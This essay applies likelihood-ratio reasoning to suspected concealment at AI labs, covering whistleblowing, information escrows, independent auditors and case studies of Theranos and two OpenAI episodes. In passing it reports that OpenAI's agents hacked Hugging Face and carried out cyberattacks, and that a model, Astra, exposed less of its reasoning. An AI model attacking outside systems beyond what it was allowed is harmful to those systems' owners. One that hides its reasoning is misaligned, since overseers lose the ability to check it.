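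In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. Codebreakers had read the message by October, but the commanders in Hawaii never received it. The navy there also thought the army was on full alert, when it was only guarding against sabotage, and the army thought the navy was flying long-range patrols, which it mostly wasn't.

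The harbour message stood out less at the time than it does now, because Japan was also asking about ships in other ports. According to a review from Air University Press, Dahl thinks the Americans had too little precise intelligence before Pearl Harbor, rather than enough that they misread. If he is right, pooling everything they had would have helped less than Wohlstetter's readers tend to assume.

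Pooling could make a great difference at the engineer's lab. The security team, the finance team and the evaluator each know of a different sign, which alone puts the probability of a plan at 2%. Only someone who hears from all three could reach 67%, and that figure assumes the signs are independent and nobody has hidden anything. If concealment reduces each likelihood ratio to 3.3, the three signs together put the probability at 7%, compared with 0.7% for any one of them.

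But people who pool their suspicions can also make one another more suspicious, as the hospital staff did in the de Berk case. It is safer for staff in each office to record what they saw, and when, before they hear from the other offices.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on company fraud also finds that knowledge of wrongdoing is widely scattered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. No single group made as much as a fifth of the detections. Employees made about 17%, the media and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%.

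"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" explains who uncovers fraud by who had access to the information and who had a reason to use it. Employees learn a lot at work but often suffer for speaking. Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly identified, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

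Employees would probably matter more at an AI lab. Journalists and investors can study a listed company's accounts, but they have no comparable public record of how executives use an internal model.

### Information escrows

Few people want to be the first to accuse a powerful person, but many would support an accusation someone else had made. An *information escrow* is meant to solve this problem by letting a witness leave a sealed report with a trusted holder, who releases it only if somebody else deposits a matching one. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), with sexual harassment as a main example.

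Suppose five people have each seen something wrong. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it openly, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. If each has a 30% chance of using an escrow that releases reports once it has two, there is a 47% chance that their reports will be released. But if there are only two witnesses, the escrow does slightly worse than open reporting (9% compared with 10%), and if there is only one, the report is never released.

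The best-known real system is Callisto, a non-profit that began offering escrow for sexual assault reports at American colleges in 2015. By its own figures, about 15% of those who used the matching system found a match, and student victims who visited its website were several times more likely to make an official report than other victims. The second figure is weak evidence that the website led to more reports, since people already thinking of reporting were more likely to visit.

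A field experiment on a related method gives stronger evidence that people report more when they are protected. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints regardless of what the workers had said, so managers could not be sure who had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%. The survey also found that victims were often the only ones in their teams, a situation in which an escrow fails.

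No published study appears to have tested an escrow on executive misconduct. A lab that tried one would have to define a match carefully. The sixty people who lost access to the engineer's model all saw the same notice, so sixty deposits about it would amount to one sign. It would be better to match *different* observations about the same model or executives, such as the sealed logs and the unnamed computing job. Witnesses should also be able to release their own reports, in case nobody else comes forward.

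### Who could assemble the pieces in late 2026

A board committee is in the best position to pool what staff know, because it can question the security team, the finance team and the evaluators on the same day and act on their answers. The White House accord of September 2026 asks each signatory to have such a committee and an outside auditor or evaluator who reports to it. Those reports are meant to cover models, so directors would need to add executives' access, exemptions and computing jobs to the agenda. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no law enforces them.

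*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that companies under a voluntary system will share what suits them and hide the rest. Koch, Turner and Scorah support AI whistleblowers, so they have a stake in the question, but there is good evidence that an auditor's independence matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. That arrangement failed, and a lab that picks and pays its own auditor has the same one. The experiment instead gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

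Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Until then, much depends on embedded evaluators, who would work inside a lab for long periods and could compare what different teams tell them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, verify its safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI let METR and another research group in for only six days after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that critics thought this was too little time and access.

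State officials receive some information too. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan, and that companies have wide discretion over what to report. Officials who already suspect a problem can demand more information. At the start of October 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents.

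Staff hold many pieces of the evidence, and the law affects where they can safely take them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law made to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and must not pass a report on to any officer or director accused in it.

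The engineer may not qualify, because she builds models and doesn't manage risk. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. Five executives who keep a model to themselves may not have broken any. If she had evidence that they were misleading investors, federal law would protect her for reporting it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can also pay rewards.

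None of this covers a report to an outside safety group or a journalist. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to either. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an outside group may be unable to keep them. But the rule makes it harder to pool information, because an evaluator may be the only person who has the facts missing from the engineer's account.

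An escrow faces the same obstacle, because depositing a sealed report with an independent charity could itself be an unprotected disclosure. The board committee could avoid this by appointing the holder, making deposits an authorised internal channel, and denying executives access to the reports. Embedded evaluators could receive similar written permission to discuss specified records with staff. Without that permission, the engineer should take what she knows about the logs to a director or a government official, and get legal advice before comparing notes with the evaluator.

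## Three cases worked through: Theranos and two episodes at OpenAI

The engineer's case and its likelihood ratios were invented for the example. Real cases don't come with such figures, and the most important facts often emerge last. An investigator can still ask the same questions about each case. What could people see at the time, and what else would have explained it? Which signs favored one explanation over another, and did those signs have separate causes? What response did they justify? She should answer these questions before looking at what came out later.

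Below, a "weak" sign has a likelihood ratio that is probably under 2, and a "strong" sign has one that is probably over 10. These labels are judgements, since nobody has measured the ratios.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a California blood-testing company, in 2003. She claimed its technology could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In 2013 the company began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion.

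Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in autumn 2013, soon after university. Cheung processed samples in the laboratory, and Shultz worked at first on the team that checked the accuracy of the Edison, the company's own testing device. Both left in April 2014. The main sources for what they saw are Cheung's testimony at Holmes's trial in 2021 and Shultz's account to John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company and later wrote *Bad Blood* (2018).

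Before testing patients' blood, a laboratory runs samples whose correct values it already knows. Cheung testified that the Edisons often failed these checks, and that staff threw out outlying readings so the machines would pass. Shultz found a company report that said the Edison's test for a sexually transmitted disease caught 95% of infections. In the two experiments behind the report, the test caught 65% and 80%.

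They also learned how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends laboratories samples of unknown content and compares their results. Laboratories have to test these samples the same way they test patients' samples. According to Carreyrou, Theranos reported results from ordinary commercial machines, even for tests it ran on Edisons for patients. When staff tried the same samples on Edisons, the results were often quite different.

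Finally, the company was extremely secretive. Managers kept teams apart and discouraged them from discussing their work, and most employees could not enter the room that held the Edisons.

There were at least three explanations. Theranos could have been an honest start-up that had a good product and feared larger rivals, an honest start-up with a bad laboratory, or a company deceiving people about what its device could do.

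| Sign | Innocent explanation | Strength as evidence of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Managers keep teams apart | Protecting trade secrets | Weak |
| The device often fails quality checks | An immature product | Weak, though strong evidence of a danger to patients |
| Staff discard outlying readings | A written rule for faulty readings | Moderate, or strong if no such rule exists |
| A report gives 95% where the experiments gave 65% and 80% | Further experiments that Shultz had not seen | Strong once someone rules that out |
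| The outside body gets results from a different machine | A misunderstanding of the rules | Strong, especially if it continues after a complaint |

Theranos's secrecy, which drew much attention afterwards, was close to worthless as evidence of wrongdoing. Apple is also famous for keeping its teams apart, and Holmes openly admired Apple. The failed checks were more alarming, but an honest laboratory that was struggling would have them too. It would not hide them from the people entitled to know. The best signs were therefore those that let someone compare what the company knew with what it told others.

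The signs were also less independent than they look. One unreliable machine would produce failed checks, outlying readings and disappointing experiments, so those three should count as little more than one sign. But an unreliable machine doesn't explain why the company used different machines for the proficiency tests, because somebody had to decide to do that.

Independent evidence existed outside the laboratory, where neither of them could see it. The Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Holmes had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when the company made little more than $100,000. Theranos had also given Walgreens and investors a favourable report on its technology that carried Pfizer's logo. Pfizer had not written the report, and Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logo herself. Any recipient could have found this out by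 calling Pfizer.

Shultz's response was close to what the evidence justified. In March 2014 he wrote under a false name to the New York State health department, which runs a proficiency testing programme, to ask whether the rules allowed the practice. An official replied that it was a form of cheating. Without accusing anyone, Shultz had turned a puzzling sign into a strong one within days. He then emailed his concerns to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, replied contemptuously, belittling Shultz's grasp of statistics. Shultz resigned. He also failed to persuade his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board.

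Because patients were relying on the results, a report to a regulator was justified by then, even if fraud was less likely than incompetence. Cheung made one in September 2015, about 17 months after she left, when the company's lawyers were already pursuing both of them. Federal inspectors arrived within days. They concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy, and found that 29% of the quality checks on the company's own devices had failed in October 2014. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results.

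In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the four counts about patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts against him, including those about patients. The Holmes verdict establishes only that she lied to investors, which Cheung and Shultz had little chance to see, so the inspection is better confirmation of what they observed.

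Theranos also makes the method look better than it is, because writers choose the case knowing how it ended. Suppose that in the 2010s there were 200 health start-ups with walled-off teams, failed quality checks and worried junior staff, and that ten of them were frauds. Only one in twenty start-ups with those signs would then be a fraud, but anyone who studied only the ten frauds would find the signs every time. Nobody has counted the real start-ups that showed these signs and were honest, and there is little demand for books about them.

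The Theranos case also had features that an AI lab mostly lacks: a written rule about proficiency samples, an office that would answer a stranger's question about it, and inspectors who could enter the laboratory. But one of its strongest warning signs applies directly to AI labs. A laboratory that sends inspectors results from one machine and patients results from another is doing much the same as an AI lab that gives outside evaluators a different model from the one its executives use.

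### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors who voted to remove him were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They had clear legal authority because a non-profit board controlled the whole company.

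Much of the directors' evidence became public only in October 2025, when Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had compiled a 52-page memo at the request of independent directors. He began it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he did not show it to Altman. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

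The journalist Keach Hagey describes one of the incidents in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told Murati that, according to the legal department, a new model did not need to go before OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he was puzzled that Altman had that impression. Toner gave other examples in a 2024 podcast. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

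One explanation is that Altman was a careless communicator in a chaotic company. Another is that the board was in an ordinary power struggle with a strong chief executive, and unhappy subordinates had given it material to use against him. Or he may have been deliberately misleading the directors. Nobody produced evidence of a covert plan to gain power beyond the company, so the relevant base rate is how often chief executives mislead their boards.

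The examples differ widely in strength. The board's surprise at ChatGPT is weak evidence, because OpenAI released it as a low-key research preview and hardly anyone there expected it to become so popular. The start-up fund is slightly stronger evidence, though OpenAI said that the ownership was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. A false account of legal advice would be much stronger, because an executive would have used a specific false statement to avoid a safety check. But a busy executive can misremember a conversation with a lawyer, so an investigator would want to know how often such errors happened and whether they always suited him.

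The common source is a bigger difficulty. Suppose we start from the 10% base rate for misleading investors, and the memo described four incidents, each three times as likely if Altman was deceiving people as if he wasn't. If the incidents were independent, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 81:9, a probability of 90%. If they all reflected one executive's unfavourable reading of him, the first would raise the probability to 25% and the other three would add little. The figures are invented. Toner's examples came partly from directors' own dealings with Altman, so the evidence was probably partly independent.

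Sutskever's testimony shows how easily a second-hand claim got into the memo. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

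On this evidence, the directors had ample reason to open an inquiry. They could have hired an outside law firm, told it to preserve the records, interviewed Murati, Lightcap and the lawyer separately, and then put the contradictions to Altman. Instead, they went from a private memo to a dismissal and a public accusation. Toner has explained that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he knew their plans. This is a serious argument, because a chief executive who is deceiving a board is well placed to frustrate its inquiry. But the directors didn't need to warn him until they had secured the documents, and they could have prepared an explanation for staff in the meantime.

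The directors had not prepared one. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied much of the board's evidence, both signed. Altman was back within a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

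The letter was powerful, but it was very weak evidence about Altman's candour. Most signatories had not seen the memo, and they stood to lose a planned sale of their shares if the company collapsed. Staff in that position would probably have signed whether or not he had misled the board, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

OpenAI then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The company published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors had not caused the decision. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require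 his removal and that they had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Altman regained his board seat and said he should have handled a dispute with one former director with more grace.

The summary explains why the directors acted, but leaves open whether each thing they believed was true. A board would lose trust in a chief executive who had misled it, and also in one it wrongly believed had done so. "Loss of trust" therefore does little to show which explanation is right, although people often read it as clearing him of dishonesty.

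Later events moved some observers towards the board's side. The Decoder, citing a Vox report, counted at least seven safety employees who had left OpenAI in the months after November 2023, amid a reported loss of trust in Altman. Lawfare argued that such departures made it harder to see the episode as pure corporate politics. The departures are some evidence for that view, but several could have resulted from the failed dismissal itself. Sutskever, for instance, would have had an awkward future at the company whether or not Altman was honest. OpenAI had also fired two of the seven over alleged leaks, so they did not leave by choice.

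The directors failed much more clearly in their communication than in their evidence. They had material that deserved investigation, some of it specific enough to check, but they hadn't checked enough of it to prove their case. They also gave 770 employees no information with which to judge it. If they had published even two documented contradictions, with Altman's answers, the staff might still have chosen him, but they would have known something about the dispute.

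### OpenAI, October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July hack of Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the case. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI has said that the three broke its rules on information. In its first statement, it accused them of violating policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than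 once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not publicly identified the information.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking anything and say they stayed within the norms of their jobs. Each describes a different reason for dismissal. Korbak says managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says they told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

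*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gave a fuller account later that month. On 1 September the news site The Information had published a story saying that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

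Balesni told the Journal that investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak. Greenblatt denies passing any confidential information to reporters. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

#### Three explanations, and what separates them

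OpenAI may have been enforcing its security rules, possibly harshly or mistakenly. It may have been retaliating against people who had pressed it to let outsiders see more. Or the dismissals may be part of a wider effort by executives to weaken the checks on themselves. The table compares how well each explanation fits the main signs.

| Sign | Enforcing security rules | Retaliation | Weakening internal checks |
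|---|---|---|---|
| The inquiry followed a press leak about a model's design | Expected | Possible, as a pretext | Possible, as a pretext |
| Some of the three used disappearing messages with a suspected leaker | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| The three report differing reasons, with nothing specific in writing | Somewhat surprising | Expected | Expected |
| Many other outspoken staff kept their jobs | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Possible |
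| METR received new access in November | Expected | Possible | Surprising |
| That access fell short of what Altman had promised | Possible | Possible | Expected |

The leak is fairly good evidence that a real security inquiry took place. OpenAI also had another reason to be nervous, if The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* is right that police had arrested a man some weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms. Labs normally guard their model designs. Anthropic was enthusiastic about outside evaluators and agreed to give METR staff access much like that of employees, but when it told its own employees to share information freely, it excluded a few categories, including model architectures. That is roughly the kind of information OpenAI says it suspected had leaked.

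But a real inquiry doesn't prove that these three people leaked anything. Nobody has published how many of OpenAI's safety staff use disappearing Signal messages with outside colleagues. If half of them do, finding such messages on two or three phones is weak evidence. It would be stronger if the company had clearly told staff not to use Signal for this work, but Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

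The differing explanations are the best evidence for retaliation. Wiblin argues that the reasons the researchers report looked like pretexts, because they were weak and differed from one another even though the dismissals were simultaneous. An employer with a strong case can usually put it in a letter. The reported explanations for Wang's firing are also inconsistent. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening the executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The company may have objected to something she did with the contents, though she says she shared them with nobody. A director could ask for the mail server's records, which would show how often she opened the messages.

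But companies have innocent reasons to say little. Lawyers tell them to, details could expose the secret they are protecting, and publicly accusing former employees risks a lawsuit. So OpenAI's public silence is weak evidence. Its failure to give the three a written explanation in private, if their account is accurate, is harder to excuse.

Anyone who thinks the researchers were fired simply for speaking out also has to explain why so few people were fired. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for "pacing" AI development, a term that Wang coined. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes staff influential enough to help move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, and reports that its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Executives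 under that much pressure would have a motive to make an example of somebody. But they had also tolerated a lot of open dissent, which is some evidence against the idea that dissent alone was enough to get people fired.

The explanations can also be true together. Managers might have found a genuine breach and punished it severely because the people involved were a nuisance. This would be selective enforcement, and evidence that the three broke a rule would not exclude it. The way to test for it is to compare how OpenAI treated others who did the same thing. The security team questioned other employees in the same inquiry, so anyone with access to the files may be able to make this comparison.

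#### Whether there is a pattern

Critics have pointed to earlier dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In early 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*).

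These cases are worth noting, but they have no comparison group. Suppose OpenAI had fired 25 people for leaks since 2024, five of them safety staff. If safety staff made up 5% of the company, their 20% share of the dismissals would be striking. It would be less so if they talked to outsiders far more than other employees, which seems likely given their work. Neither the total number of leak dismissals nor the share involving safety staff appears to be public. The Beiermeister case involves a different kind of accusation, so it belongs in a list of leak dismissals only if one already believes the stated reasons are false.

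The three October dismissals also don't count as three separate signs, because they came from one inquiry and probably from one decision. They meet only half of the departures row in the list of ten indicators, since nobody has reported that executives replaced the three with close associates.

Koch, Turner and Scorah note that the firings came two days after Brockman signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators. The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because by the Journal's account the inquiry began, and the security team examined the phones, before anyone signed the accord. Their stronger criticism is that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on what the information was and whether the company had authorised them to share it.

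#### What the evidence justified, then and later

On the day the news broke, Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI "looks like" it was firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand transparency. Common Dreams also quoted Shaunna Thomas of the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, who accused the company of punishing insiders for their warnings. The demand for transparency was reasonable even on such thin evidence, but the accusation was premature because nobody outside the company then knew what the three had shared, or with whom.

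Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote, as Nolan reported, that he had no firm opinion because he did not know what information the employees had shared or who had received it. He also pointed out that a lack of legal protection for such disclosures would not make the firings right. His was the best public response at the time, because those two unknown facts would help most in distinguishing between the explanations. Later reporting has partly answered who received the information by naming the outside researcher whom OpenAI suspected, but what the employees shared is still unknown.

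The dismissals affected other staff, whatever anyone's motives were. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but this is plausible, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid. OpenAI could reduce this fear without conceding anything about the firings by publishing rules on which channels staff may use with evaluators and what they may discuss. The researchers asked for such rules, and NPR reported an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that 20 Democratic members of Congress had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

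Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or shrink its work with METR. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what assessors could receive as needed, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is fairly strong evidence against the worst version of the fear, because a company determined to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to invite back the group that had just embarrassed it.

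But the access was narrower than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argues that the programme does not meet the pledge. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

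The limits on conversation matter most for someone like the engineer. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Rules like these would make sense if OpenAI feared leaks, but they would also suit an executive who wanted to know which staff were talking to evaluators, so they do little to show which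 explanation is right.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on the same day over its agents' cyberattacks. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents. No court has tested the complaint, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The suit adds little evidence of a wider plan, because it is not about the firings and a company that expects to be sued often tells investigators no more than it must.

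On the public evidence, a security inquiry that ended in harsh or selective punishment seems somewhat more likely than either straightforward enforcement of clear rules or pure retaliation. The facts are incomplete, and one document could overturn this judgement. A wider effort to weaken internal checks is even less likely, though it would matter more if true. Nobody has shown that either OpenAI episode was a covert power grab. The 2023 allegations concerned candour with the board, and the 2026 allegations concern the treatment of employees.

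OpenAI's directors are far better placed than outsiders to settle the matter. They could read the investigators' findings, ask what the company had told staff about Signal before September, and compare the three with the other employees the security team questioned. If the findings identify a specific secret and a clear rule, and others who broke the rule also lost their jobs, the suspicion of retaliation would mostly disappear. If the findings contain only chats with an evaluator the company itself had brought in, the directors should ask who decided on the dismissals and why.
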